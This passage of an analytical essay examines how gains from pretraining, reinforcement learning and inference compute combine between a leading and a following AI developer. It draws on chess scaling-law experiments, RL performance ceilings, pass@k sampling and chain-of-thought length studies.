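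Other researchers also think that scale-dependent gains are important. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that much of the measured efficiency progress may come from scaling up a few changes of this kind rather than from many separate inventions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that trying to limit algorithmic progress without also limiting compute will probably fail. If the largest gains appear only at large scales, restricting a follower's chips may also reduce what it gains from better methods.

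Larger models don't always gain more from a technique. Davidson and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning and tool use often help large models more than small ones. But Lifland and colleagues note that OpenAI reported smaller gains from fine-tuning GPT-4 than from fine-tuning GPT-3.5. If a technique's CEG shrinks with scale, it would narrow the gap between two developers who both adopt it.

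### Newer tests of optimizers, image models and data

Some improvements to optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training, do stack. *OmniOpt* (2026) compares many modern optimizers and tests two refinements to one called Muon. One refinement affects the size of each adjustment, and the other affects how momentum from earlier adjustments enters it. In a Transformer with 1 billion weights, perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, was 13.64 with either refinement alone and 13.58 with both.

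The refinements therefore didn't make each other redundant, and *OmniOpt* describes them as partially stackable. For gains this small, adding the reductions in perplexity is almost the same as multiplying CEGs, because the slope of performance against compute hardly changes over such a small range. But a perplexity improvement of 0.06 is less than 0.5%, so the result is weak evidence about techniques that are claimed to cut compute by a factor of ten.

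The same refinements were tested in Gated DeltaNet, a network that replaces the Transformer's attention mechanism with one that needs less compute. One refinement alone reduced perplexity from 24.26 to 24.02 and the other reduced it to 24.12, but their gains were no longer additive. *OmniOpt* concludes that whether optimizer components are orthogonal depends on the architecture. If two developers use different architectures, an analyst can't assume that a combination works equally well for both.

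A change can even be harmful at small scales and useful at large ones. Most models that handle images use a separate network, a visual encoder, to turn each image into a form the language model can process. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder* (2026) compares this design with models that have no encoder. Extrapolating from smaller runs, it estimates that the encoder-free design becomes more efficient on multimodal data at around 10^22 FLOP, so a developer that tested the idea far below that scale would reject it.

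The crossover also depends on how a developer spends its compute. If it trains a model of fixed size on five times the usual amount of data, the crossover comes later, because encoder-free models benefit more from being larger. The leader in the running example put its entire pretraining advantage into data. An improvement that favours larger models could therefore help the leader less than we would expect from its fourfold advantage.

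Interactions between data and model design could matter more than any of these. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compare the effects of newer model recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, with those of newer datasets. The recipes include changes to optimizers, normalisation and activation functions similar to those Gundlach's team tested. The datasets range from about 9 billion tokens of web pages linked and upvoted on Reddit to much larger collections filtered by a trained classifier. Better data accounted for most of the improvement, although Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

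Gundlach and colleagues didn't test datasets. Their total of 76 at small scales includes a factor of 3 for data, which they took from other research and multiplied in as if it were independent of the other factors. If data contributed much more than that, it is the largest factor in the product, and they didn't measure how it interacts with the rest.

Testing every combination is expensive because the number of models doubles with each change that a developer can use or leave out. Four changes require 16 models and ten require 1,024, even at a single scale. When two developers use different methods, an analyst can avoid most of this testing by comparing their complete recipes at the same compute, which gives one ratio with nothing to multiply. Testing the three stages takes only eight systems, with each stage set at either the follower's level or the leader's. Comparing these systems would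 show directly whether a tenfold increase in RL helps as much with the follower's pretraining as with the leader's.

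## Testing how pretraining and reinforcement learning depend on each other

An experiment with two levels of pretraining and two levels of RL shows whether their gains interact, but not how the interaction changes with scale. Measuring that change requires many base models with different amounts of pretraining, each followed by a long RL run. This would be extremely expensive with frontier models, so the best public evidence comes from small models that play chess.

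### A chess experiment that varies both stages

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models in the same sequence of stages that companies use for text models. In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. In supervised fine-tuning, they learned to imitate worked examples. Each example listed several possible continuations from a position and then the best one, which gave the models a chain of thought made entirely of chess moves. In the RL stage, the models attempted puzzles with one correct line of play, earning a reward of 1 for getting every move right and 0 otherwise.

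Using chess keeps the experiment's compute low because a program can check every move and even small models play reasonably well. The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, on between 200 million and 52 billion tokens. For the main experiment, they ran RL on four of the sizes (20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights), starting from models with different amounts of pretraining, which gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. They set aside a few further runs, on models with 32 and 410 million weights, to check the results. They counted the RL compute used to generate the attempts as well as to update the weights, so their count is comparable with those for the leader and the follower.

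### The joint scaling law

For each of the 36 runs, Shen and colleagues fitted a straight line to the score against the logarithm of RL compute. They then looked for properties of the base model that predict the line's height and slope. The resulting law is

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10 C − log10 C₀)

R is the share of medium-to-hard puzzles the model solves in one attempt, and C is the RL compute. L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of weights, and T is the number of pretraining tokens. C₀ is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10^20 FLOP. When C equals C₀, the second term is zero, so f(L) is the value of R after that much RL. The factor g is the gain in R from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

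The fitted height is

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 × L)

Under this formula, cutting the loss from 0.50 to 0.46 raises the score after RL from 24 to 38 per cent. The slope g rises linearly with log10 T and log10 N. The researchers refitted the law four times, leaving out one model size each time. In these refits, ten times as many pretraining tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, and ten times as many weights added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

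Pretraining loss predicts the height very well. The rank correlation between the two, whose size would be 1 if the loss predicted the order of the scores exactly, was 0.93 at 10^16 FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10^20. The second figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because not every run reached 10^20 FLOP. With the paper's settings, even the longest run of a 20-million-weight model would use less than 10^19 FLOP, so its score at 10^20 comes from extending the fitted line. The slope is harder to predict than the height, as its correlation with the logarithm of pretraining tokens was 0.84.

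The researchers also predicted each run from a law fitted to the other 35. The typical error was 1.9 points, or 1.0 if they used the base model's measured loss instead of estimating it from N and T. When they predicted all the 680-million-weight models from the smaller ones, the typical error was 4.8 points. That is more than twice what ten times more pretraining adds to the slope, so the law is unreliable for models much larger than those it was fitted to.

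Shen and colleagues also checked the pattern on a language model with about 1 billion weights. They trained it on up to 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text, and took 14 versions from different points in the run. They gave each version the same fine-tuning, then RL on mathematics problems. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score after RL, and the slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens.

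The researchers let the learning rate fall to zero before fine-tuning each version, which helps make the comparison fair. Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) found in *EvoLM* that a model taken from the middle of a long run, without this step, does worse than one trained for the same number of tokens on a complete schedule. The mathematics check is still limited because it uses only one model size and so cannot test how the law depends on N.

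### Points gained and compute saved

In the chess law, a developer with four times as much pretraining data as another gains about 1 more point of accuracy from each tenfold increase in RL. This interaction is measured in accuracy, but an effective-compute gap requires the amount of pretraining that would have the same effect as the extra RL. The two measures can give different results, as these invented scores show.

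| Pretraining compute | Score with the original RL | Score with 100 times more RL | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 units | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 100 units | 40 | 80 | 40 |

Using 100 times more RL doubles every base model's score, so it adds four times as many points to the best model as to the worst. Ten times more pretraining also doubles the score at every level, so it always has the same effect as 100 times more RL. The exchange exponent is therefore 0.5 throughout, and the gains are orthogonal even though the number of points RL adds depends on the base model.

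Something similar probably explains part of the chess result. If scores follow an S-shaped curve, a better base model may gain more from RL simply because it starts on a steeper part of the curve. Shen and colleagues found low slopes for the strongest models on the easiest puzzles, where those models were close to a perfect score.

To test for an interaction in compute, a researcher can take base models with increasing amounts of pretraining, train one copy of each with a small amount of RL and another with a large amount, and plot score against the logarithm of pretraining compute. The horizontal distance between the two curves is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of the extra RL. If this distance grows as pretraining compute increases, RL is worth more to the developer with the better base model. Switching to another measure that ranks the models in the same order would change the heights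 of the curves but not the horizontal distances between them.

Shen and colleagues report the interaction in points, but we can use their formulas to estimate it roughly in compute. Suppose the follower's chess model has a loss of 0.50, of which 0.06 is error from limited data, and ten times more RL adds 4 points to its score. These starting values are invented. The rest of the calculation uses the fitted height, a slope that rises by 1.7 points for each tenfold increase in data, and the researchers' estimate that the data error falls in proportion to T^(−0.68). Model size stays fixed, as in the running example.

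| Pretraining data | Score with 10^19 FLOP of RL | Score with 10^20 FLOP of RL | CEG of the extra RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The follower's | 20.2 | 24.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 times as much | 31.8 | 36.8 | 3.1 |
| 16 times as much | 37.5 | 43.6 | No amount of data is enough |

The leader has four times the follower's data and ten times its RL, which gives it a score of 36.8. With its original RL, the follower would need about 12 times its present data to match that score. An analyst who measured RL's CEG on the follower's model would get 1.5 and calculate a gap of 4 × 1.5, or 6, which is too low. The correct calculation uses the CEG at the leader's level of pretraining, which is 3.1, and gives 4 × 3.1, or about 12. A single exchange exponent cannot produce both results, because the exponent for a tenfold RL ratio is 0.18 on the follower's base model and 0.49 on the leader's.

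The steeper slope is only part of the reason. If ten times more RL added exactly 4 points at both levels, the CEGs would still be 1.5 and 2.0, because extra data improves the leader's model less than the follower's. So pretraining and RL can interact when their effects are measured in compute even if they don't interact in accuracy.

The real difference between two language models could be smaller than in the chess results. Loss falls much faster with extra data in chess, where the exponent is 0.68, than in language, where it is usually about 0.28, so extra data stops helping the chess models sooner. A follower could also train a larger model and match scores that it couldn't reach at its present size with any amount of data.

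### The best split between the two stages

Shen and colleagues used the law to find how to divide a given compute budget for the highest score. As the budget grew, larger models did best. Under the fitted law, the best share for RL rose from about 20 per cent of total compute for a model with 50 million weights to about 28 per cent for one with 680 million. In the actual runs of the 20-million-weight model, the RL share that gave the best result at each budget rose from 5 to 32 per cent.

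The best split also gives the exchange exponent, *e*. Raising RL compute by 1 per cent has the same effect as raising pretraining compute by *e* per cent. One extra FLOP of RL therefore has the same effect as *e* × P/R extra FLOP of pretraining, where P and R now stand for the compute used in pretraining and RL. At the best split, an extra FLOP must be equally useful in either stage, because otherwise moving compute from one to the other would raise the score. So *e* × P/R equals 1, which means *e* equals R/P.

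An RL share of 20 per cent leaves 80 per cent for pretraining, which implies an exponent of 0.25, while a share of 28 per cent implies 0.39. Both figures ignore the compute for supervised fine-tuning, which takes up a larger share of small budgets, so the true rise in the exponent is probably somewhat smaller. Ord's estimate of one third falls between the two figures, but it is based on such different evidence that the agreement may be a coincidence.

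A rise in RL's share is evidence against all the combination rules with fixed constants. If a FLOP costs the same in both stages, the product of powers, the minimum and every constant-elasticity function between them each predict a best split that doesn't change with budget. A weighted sum predicts that the best split puts all the compute into the stage with the larger weight. The evidence for the rise isn't very precise, because many splits near the best one give almost the same score, but the whole range of good splits moved towards RL as the budget grew.

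The follower in the running example has used one-eleventh of its training compute for RL, and the leader one-fifth. With an exponent of one third, an extra FLOP of RL would be worth about 3.3 FLOP of pretraining to the follower and about 1.3 to the leader. The follower could therefore close part of the gap with relatively little compute by shifting its split toward RL, though the benefit would shrink as its RL share rose.

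This advice depends on what the developer wants to improve. For the larger chess models, RL did little to improve pass@16, the share of puzzles a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. Extra pretraining often helped more.

### Ceilings on reinforcement learning

A straight line on a graph of score against the logarithm of compute would eventually pass 100 per cent. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their law is only a local approximation to an S-shaped curve. The version in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* is

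R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before RL, A is the ceiling, M is the RL compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how quickly the score approaches the ceiling. For a model with 8 billion weights, the fitted ceiling was a score of 61 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, and B was 1.92. With those values, increasing RL compute tenfold from M takes the model from half of its total gain to almost 99 per cent. Another tenfold increase adds only about 1 per cent of the gain.

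Shen and colleagues estimated RL performance ceilings for ten chess models with 20 million weights, the only size for which their runs were long enough. The ceilings ranged from 12 to 47 per cent, and models with lower pretraining loss generally had higher ones. This is the strongest evidence for a bottleneck. If the leader's pretraining has also raised its ceiling, the follower may be unable to catch up through RL alone. An RL ratio of 10 can make a large difference or almost none, depending on how near the two developers are to their ceilings.

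An extrapolation from a short run can easily miss a ceiling. In the paper that proposed the S-shaped curve, an ordinary power law fitted to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The S-shaped curve, fitted to the same data, predicted a ceiling of 64.5 per cent, close to where the run levelled off.

One reply is that a ceiling belongs to a particular training recipe and can rise when developers improve that recipe. Allowing longer chains of thought during training, or using more problems for each update, raised the fitted ceiling of the 8-billion-weight model from 61 to 64.5 per cent. In a plainer recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Removing that change from the researchers' best recipe made little difference, so improvements to the ceiling can overlap, as other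 improvements do.

A larger model can raise the ceiling too. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion weights for each token, had a fitted ceiling of 71 per cent. It overtook the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL compute. This supports the bottleneck argument more than it rebuts it, because it means that the base model limited what RL could achieve on the smaller model. Better recipes do answer the argument when two developers have different methods, but the leader and the follower have the same methods, so any improvement would be available to both.

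### Saturation and overtraining

More pretraining can also stop helping. Qi and colleagues trained more than 100 language models, mostly with 1 or 4 billion weights, to see how gains carry over from one training stage to the next. Scores after fine-tuning and RL improved little once pretraining exceeded about 80 to 160 tokens per weight. Gains from RL levelled off after roughly four to eight passes over 100,000 problems.

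The table gives average scores on two sets of mathematics problems, with one answer per problem. Every model had the same extra training on mathematical text before fine-tuning and the same amount of RL after it.

| Weights | General pretraining tokens | Score before RL | Score after RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80 billion | 12.1 | 18.0 | 5.9 |
| 1 billion | 160 billion | 12.8 | 17.5 | 4.7 |
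| 1 billion | 320 billion | 14.1 | 20.1 | 6.0 |
| 4 billion | 80 billion | 11.3 | 15.7 | 4.4 |
| 4 billion | 160 billion | 22.0 | 27.8 | 5.8 |

RL added between 4.4 and 6.0 points and did not clearly help the better-pretrained models more. These results don't contradict the chess law, because they only compare models with and without RL, and a difference of 1 or 2 points could easily be noise. But they show that the interaction in accuracy is not always large enough to see.

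The smaller model scored 18.0 with 80 billion general tokens and RL, but only 14.1 with four times as many general tokens and no RL. The CEG of the RL stage was therefore above 4, measured in general pretraining data. This estimate compares RL with adding data to a small model that was already close to saturation. At 160 billion tokens, the larger model scored higher without RL than the smaller one did with it.

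The kind of pretraining mattered as well. Without the extra mathematical text, RL made the 1-billion-weight model worse on some measures, and the gain from RL grew as Qi and colleagues added more of that text. If the leader's fourfold pretraining advantage came from text unrelated to its RL tasks, it might do little to increase the leader's gain from RL.

More pretraining may even do harm. Qi and colleagues cite Springer and colleagues on "catastrophic overtraining", in which prolonged pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its weights, so later tuning makes it forget more. Qi and colleagues found a milder effect in their own 1-billion-weight models, which got worse beyond 160 billion tokens at some tasks outside mathematics when allowed several attempts. On the mathematics problems in the table, the model with the most pretraining still did better than the others of its size.

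Shen and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for saturation. If the score after RL depends on pretraining loss, and extra data reduces that loss less and less, the score will level off too, without any conflict between the stages. One of the extra chess models they used to check the law was trained on more than 400 tokens per weight, and the law's predictions for it were off by only about half a point. This is evidence against a sudden collapse from overtraining in chess, but it is little evidence about tasks unlike those in the RL stage, where Qi and colleagues saw the decline.

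Saturation is the more likely problem for the leader. If the leader uses a fourfold compute advantage only to train a model of the same size on more data, the number of tokens per weight quadruples. If the follower's model is already near saturation, this advantage will be worth much less than if the leader had also made its model larger.

### Whether RL has a general scaling law

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) used RL to train agents from scratch in two game environments, Starpilot and Craftax. Because the agents had no pretraining, the study can't test the joint law, but it does test whether RL alone scales predictably.

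The answer depended on how the researchers measured performance. Average reward was hard to extrapolate. They also used Elo, a rating from chess, which they based on which of two agents did better on the same game levels. Elo rose by 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in compute. An agent with a lead of that size beats the other about 80 per cent of the time. With 100 times more compute than in the runs used to fit the law, both agents finished about 80 points below the prediction. The forecast was still fairly good, but the shortfall in both games could be an early sign of diminishing returns.

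In Craftax, a larger agent beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, lost to it at 3×10^14 and beat it again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues think the larger agent temporarily lost its lead because the agents stopped fighting enemies while they learned to enter a dungeon, and replacing one skill with another did not require the extra capacity. The researchers doubt that a single scaling law holds for every RL environment.

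An exchange exponent from chess or mathematics may therefore be wrong for an agent that writes software or runs a business, where rewards are less clear-cut. Scale adds uncertainty too, because the follower's pretraining budget is about 1.5 million times the largest one in the chess experiment (6.5×10^19 FLOP). The S-shaped RL curves come from bigger models, but each describes only one base model, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* leaves a law that also covers pretraining compute to future work. An analyst comparing two frontier developers should therefore try a range of RL exponents, including a value near zero in case RL has reached its ceiling.

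## Testing how inference compute depends on training

A developer can use extra inference compute on a task by having the model make more attempts or by letting each attempt run longer. More attempts can often substitute for better training, but longer attempts mainly help a model that has learned to use them. Whether the leader's inference ratio multiplies with its training ratios therefore depends partly on how the leader uses its inference compute.

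### More attempts at one problem

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts. If p is this success rate and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is 9.6 per cent. If training raised the success rate to 10 per cent, a single attempt would do about as well. At low success rates, more attempts and better training are therefore close substitutes.

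If better training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 1 to 10 per cent, allowing ten attempts raises it further to 65 per cent. Multiplying 1 per cent by ten twice would give 100 per cent, but some attempts succeed on a problem that another attempt has already solved, which doesn't raise the score. These repeated successes become more common as the model improves. A model that solves a problem half the time reaches 99.9 per cent with ten attempts, so better training can add almost nothing.

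The gains still multiply when measured in attempts instead of percentage points. The original model would need about 105 attempts to reach 65 per cent, and 105 is close to 10 × 10.

A benchmark is harder to predict because its problems differ in difficulty. A model with an average success rate of 10 per cent might solve every problem one time in ten, in which case ten attempts raise its score to 65 per cent. It might instead always solve a tenth of the problems and never solve the others, in which case more attempts don't raise its score at all.

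Pass@k also assumes that somebody can tell which attempt is correct. A *verifier* is a check that does this, such as a set of tests for a program. Without one, a developer may generate a correct attempt but submit a wrong one.

### The Train-to-Test law

More attempts from a large model cost more than the same number from a small one, so the best model size depends on how many attempts the developer plans to make. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, add the number of attempts to the usual scaling law:

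L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L is the average of −log(pass@k) over a task's problems, so it falls as the model solves more of them. N is again the number of weights, D the number of training tokens and k the number of attempts. The other letters are constants that the researchers fit to experiments. With one attempt, the last term is a constant and the formula becomes the ordinary law. Because the loss is a sum of these terms, each input partly limits how much the others can reduce it.

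Making k attempts takes 2 × N × k FLOP for each token of an answer. A developer with a fixed inference budget can therefore make twice as many attempts with a model half the size.

Roberts and colleagues fitted this law, which they call Train-to-Test, to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million weights. They tested the models on four existing benchmarks and four sets of simple AI-generated questions. They also fitted a second version that predicts pass@k directly and accounts for some problems being harder than others. In both versions, the optimal model was much smaller than under the usual rule and was trained on far more data.

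The table compares the best small, heavily trained model with the best model that followed the usual rule of about 20 tokens per weight. Every model had 2.56×10^19 FLOP of training compute and an inference budget of 2×10^9 FLOP per token. The scores are pass@k in per cent, with the number of weights in brackets.

| Task | Small, heavily trained | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9 (37 million) | 27.3 (455 million) |
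| Simple reasoning | 57.9 (37 million) | 18.4 (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6 (84 million) | 5.8 (901 million) |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 1.2 (37 million) | 0.22 (611 million) |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 0.14 (149 million) | 0.07 (611 million) |

This inference budget allows 27 attempts from the model with 37 million weights but one from the model with 901 million. The small model was also trained on about 3,100 tokens per weight. The small models also did better on the other three tasks.

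The law's predictions were fairly accurate outside the data used to fit it. When Roberts and colleagues fitted it only to 85 conventionally trained models, its error on 21 heavily trained ones was 2.8 per cent, compared with 8.4 per cent for the version that predicts pass@k directly. Both versions somewhat overestimated performance. Small models also kept their advantage after fine-tuning on three of the tasks, although the best amount of extra data was lower.

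These results probably overstate how small a frontier developer's models should be. Every model in the experiment had fewer than a billion weights, none was trained with RL, and some of the scores were too low to matter in practice. A problem also counted as solved if any attempt was right, which assumes a perfect verifier.

However, the interaction with model size does not depend on those details. If a developer with four times as much pretraining compute follows the usual rule, it doubles both its model's size and its training data. Each attempt then uses twice as much compute, so a fixed amount of inference compute allows half as many attempts.

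Suppose the follower's model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts and the follower has enough inference compute for 100 attempts. It will solve the problem 63 per cent of the time. With the same inference compute, a leader whose model is twice the size can make only 50 attempts, so its model needs a success rate of about 2 per cent per attempt to do as well. At 1.5 per cent, the leader would solve the problem only 53 per cent of the time, despite having four times the pretraining compute. If the leader had kept its model the same size as the follower's and used all the extra pretraining compute to train on more data, it could still make 100 attempts. A success rate of 1.3 per cent per attempt would then solve the problem 73 per cent of the time.

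Roberts and colleagues saw the same reversal in their own models. With a fixed inference budget, models that followed the usual rule sometimes did worse as training compute grew. The leader in the running example avoids this problem because its model is the same size as the follower's.

### Whether RL and repeated attempts give the same gain

If RL only makes a model more likely to write solutions that it could already write, a developer could find the same solutions by sampling the original model more. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by measuring pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts, before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew.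 On problems published with Google's Minerva, a starting model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

In Yue and colleagues' own training run, RL raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell. A higher success rate on a problem always raises pass@k on that problem, so the curves can cross only if RL makes the model worse at some problems.

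On a hypothetical benchmark with equal numbers of easy and hard problems, RL raises the success rate on the easy problems from 10 to 60 per cent and lowers it on the hard ones from 1 to 0.5 per cent.

| Attempts per problem | Score before RL | Score after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 30.3 |
| 10 | 37.3 | 52.4 |
| 100 | 81.7 | 69.7 |

One attempt after RL is worth seven or eight attempts before it, but 100 attempts after RL are worth only about 50 before it. With many attempts, the model solves nearly all the easy problems even without RL, so RL's improvement on them adds little to the score, which then depends on the hard problems. In this case, the value of RL therefore depends on the number of attempts.

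*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that RL's advantage similarly shrank with more attempts on factual questions that models answered without written reasoning. With one or two attempts, RL-trained models often matched what their starting models achieved with 16 or 32. By 256 attempts, the gap had closed. Multiplying 256 attempts by a sixteenfold gain from RL would predict that the starting model needs 4,096 attempts to match the RL-trained model's result at 256, when it needs only about 256.

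In the same study, Yang and colleagues took questions that a starting model got wrong in its default answer and counted how often the right answer appeared in 128 random attempts. RL corrected about 52 per cent of the questions where the right answer appeared 9 to 16 times, but only 6 to 13 per cent of those where it never appeared. RL therefore helped most where a developer with a verifier could already have found the answer by sampling.

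The loss on hard problems may be a fault of current RL methods. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces it to problems that the starting model rarely solves. An RL algorithm attempts each problem a limited number of times and cannot reward a correct solution it never produces. A modified method, PBA, preserved more of these rare solutions than ordinary GRPO and did better with both one attempt and many. If the leader used a method like this, its RL advantage would shrink less as both developers made more attempts.

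### Evidence that RL adds abilities

One objection to pass@k is that a model given hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem can reach the right answer by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct. By this measure, RL improves results at every number of attempts.

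Lucky guesses can't explain all of Yue and colleagues' results. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model could solve. The starting model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of its 25. Their programming results followed the same pattern, even though a program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance.

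Stronger counter-evidence comes from problems that sampling doesn't solve. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave a model with 4 billion weights a family of puzzles in a programming language they had invented. The model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts, but it solved all of them after RL. Ordinary RL failed because no attempt earned a reward, so the researchers first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, then rewarded only complete solutions. The model solved fewer than 1 per cent of the puzzles for about 450 steps after the switch, then suddenly learned to solve nearly all of them.

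No practical number of attempts could have replaced RL in this case, but the researchers trained and tested the model on one narrow family of puzzles. Sun and colleagues conclude that RL can either sharpen old abilities or teach new ones, depending on the rewards, the training problems and their difficulty. When they tested how well new skills transfer, models did worst on problems that needed a qualitatively different strategy. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar weakness in mathematics, where RL improved isolated skills but left accuracy near zero in most tests that required new strategies.

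A more practical example is *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains a 27-billion-parameter model to write program specifications that a computer can check. With 256 attempts, the model solved 85.7 per cent of the problems before RL and 96.3 per cent after it. The RL-trained model reached 88.2 per cent with only eight attempts, so matching that without RL would take more than 32 times as many. The RL-trained model solved 33 problems that the earlier one did not, and missed only one that the earlier one solved.

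RL may also teach a model to combine skills it already has. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, presents evidence that models learn new skills this way. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied a game in which a model combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the model could handle more numbers than it had trained on, as well as expressions with unfamiliar structures. They argue that pass@k alone would not have revealed this.

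Chess experiments suggest that both effects can occur in one model. Shen and colleagues measured how RL changed the probability of each move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves that the model already favoured. RL improved pass@16 only a little in their larger models but clearly in the smallest of the four, so an overlap between RL and sampling in one model may not appear in another.

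On balance, the evidence suggests that RL and checked attempts overlap substantially on ordinary mathematics and programming problems, at least with the methods and amounts of RL in these studies. It doesn't establish how much they overlap at the frontier. Yue and colleagues used only 2,000 training problems to compare RL algorithms, and they left open whether a model trained with much more RL would beat the starting model at large k. The leader and the follower use far more RL, and we don't know which side of the dispute better describes RL at that scale.

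### Longer chains of thought

A model can also spend inference compute on a longer chain of thought. RL can reduce the need for this extra compute by teaching the model to finish sooner, or make it more useful by teaching the model to reason at greater length.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compares 20 RL-trained models with their starting models at fixed token limits. Eighteen have at most 7 billion weights, and every starting model could already write long chains of thought. Yang divides the gain in single-attempt accuracy into *finishing* (answering before the tokens run out), *reliability* (being right more often after finishing) and *reach* (solving problems that the starting model finished and got wrong in all eight attempts).

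At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more often accounted for 82 per cent of the change. The table shows how the starting models did with higher token limits on problems where RL had helped them finish more often and score higher.

| Limit at which RL had helped | Before RL, at that limit | After RL, at that limit | Before RL, with 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 44% | 68% | 80% |
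| 8,000 tokens | 38% | 65% | 59% |

Raising the token limit more than made up for the lack of RL on the problems from the 4,000-token test, and closed about three-quarters of the gap on those from the 8,000-token test. If the leader's RL mostly taught its model to be concise, the follower could close much of the gap by allowing its model more tokens. Multiplying the leader's RL and inference ratios would then count the same benefit twice.

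Allowing the starting model more tokens per answer could not replace the whole gain from RL. In 16 of the 20 comparisons, the starting model already finished at least 93 per cent of its answers within the token limit used to train its RL version, yet RL still made answers to physics problems more reliable in all 16. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets, and closer inspection suggested that the starting models usually already wrote the steps they needed but used them less reliably. A developer with a good verifier could therefore get some of the reliability gain from repeated attempts, but not from a higher token limit.

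RL can have the opposite effect on a model that starts with short answers. Shan Yang also tested Open-Reasoner-Zero, an RL-trained version of the ordinary language model Qwen2.5-7B. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, the original finished 98 per cent of its answers, but the RL-trained version finished only 65 per cent. RL and inference compute complement each other in this case, because raising the limit would let the RL-trained version complete many more answers but would help the original very little.

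Simply making a model write more is much less effective. One method appends a word such as "Wait" when the model is about to stop, so it keeps reasoning. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) tried this on two sets of mathematics problems and found that accuracy rose and then fell as the reasoning grew longer. The paper attributes even the early gains largely to greater randomness in the model's answers, not to better reasoning.

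The point at which longer reasoning stops helping also depends on the prompt. In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025), a reasoning model's accuracy on GSM8K levelled off once its token limit passed 1,024. Adding words such as "So" or "Hmm" to the end of its answer and letting it continue raised accuracy further. In another comparison in the paper, the same technique did slightly worse than the original model at some intermediate lengths and overtook it only beyond 6,144 tokens.

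RL can make these extra tokens more useful. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses RL to train a special token that prompts a model to keep reasoning, without changing the rest of the model. Wherever adding "Wait" improved accuracy, the trained token improved it more. This is direct evidence of the effect, although training one token is much more limited than a frontier RL run.

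To test whether RL makes extra reasoning tokens more valuable, an analyst has to check whether the RL-trained model's lead grows with the reasoning budget. In *BudgetThinker* (2025), the RL-trained model was more accurate than a version with only supervised fine-tuning at every budget tested. That alone does not show a complementary effect, because RL could have raised accuracy by the same amount at each budget.

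### How a verifier changes the answer

Without a verifier, a developer can use majority voting and submit the model's most common answer. Suppose 30 per cent of attempts at a problem give the correct answer, 40 per cent give the same wrong answer, and the rest are scattered among many other answers. Suppose RL then raises the correct answer's share to 45 per cent and cuts the common wrong answer's share to 30 per cent.

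| How the developer gets its answer | Chance of success before RL | Chance of success after RL |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 30% | 45% |
| Ten attempts and a perfect verifier | 97% | 99.7% |
| Majority vote over very many attempts | Close to 0 | Close to 100% |

With a perfect verifier, RL has the same effect as making 1.7 times as many attempts, so RL and sampling are substitutes. With voting, they are complements. Before RL, extra votes only make the wrong answer more certain to win, so no number of attempts could replace RL, but after RL the extra votes help.

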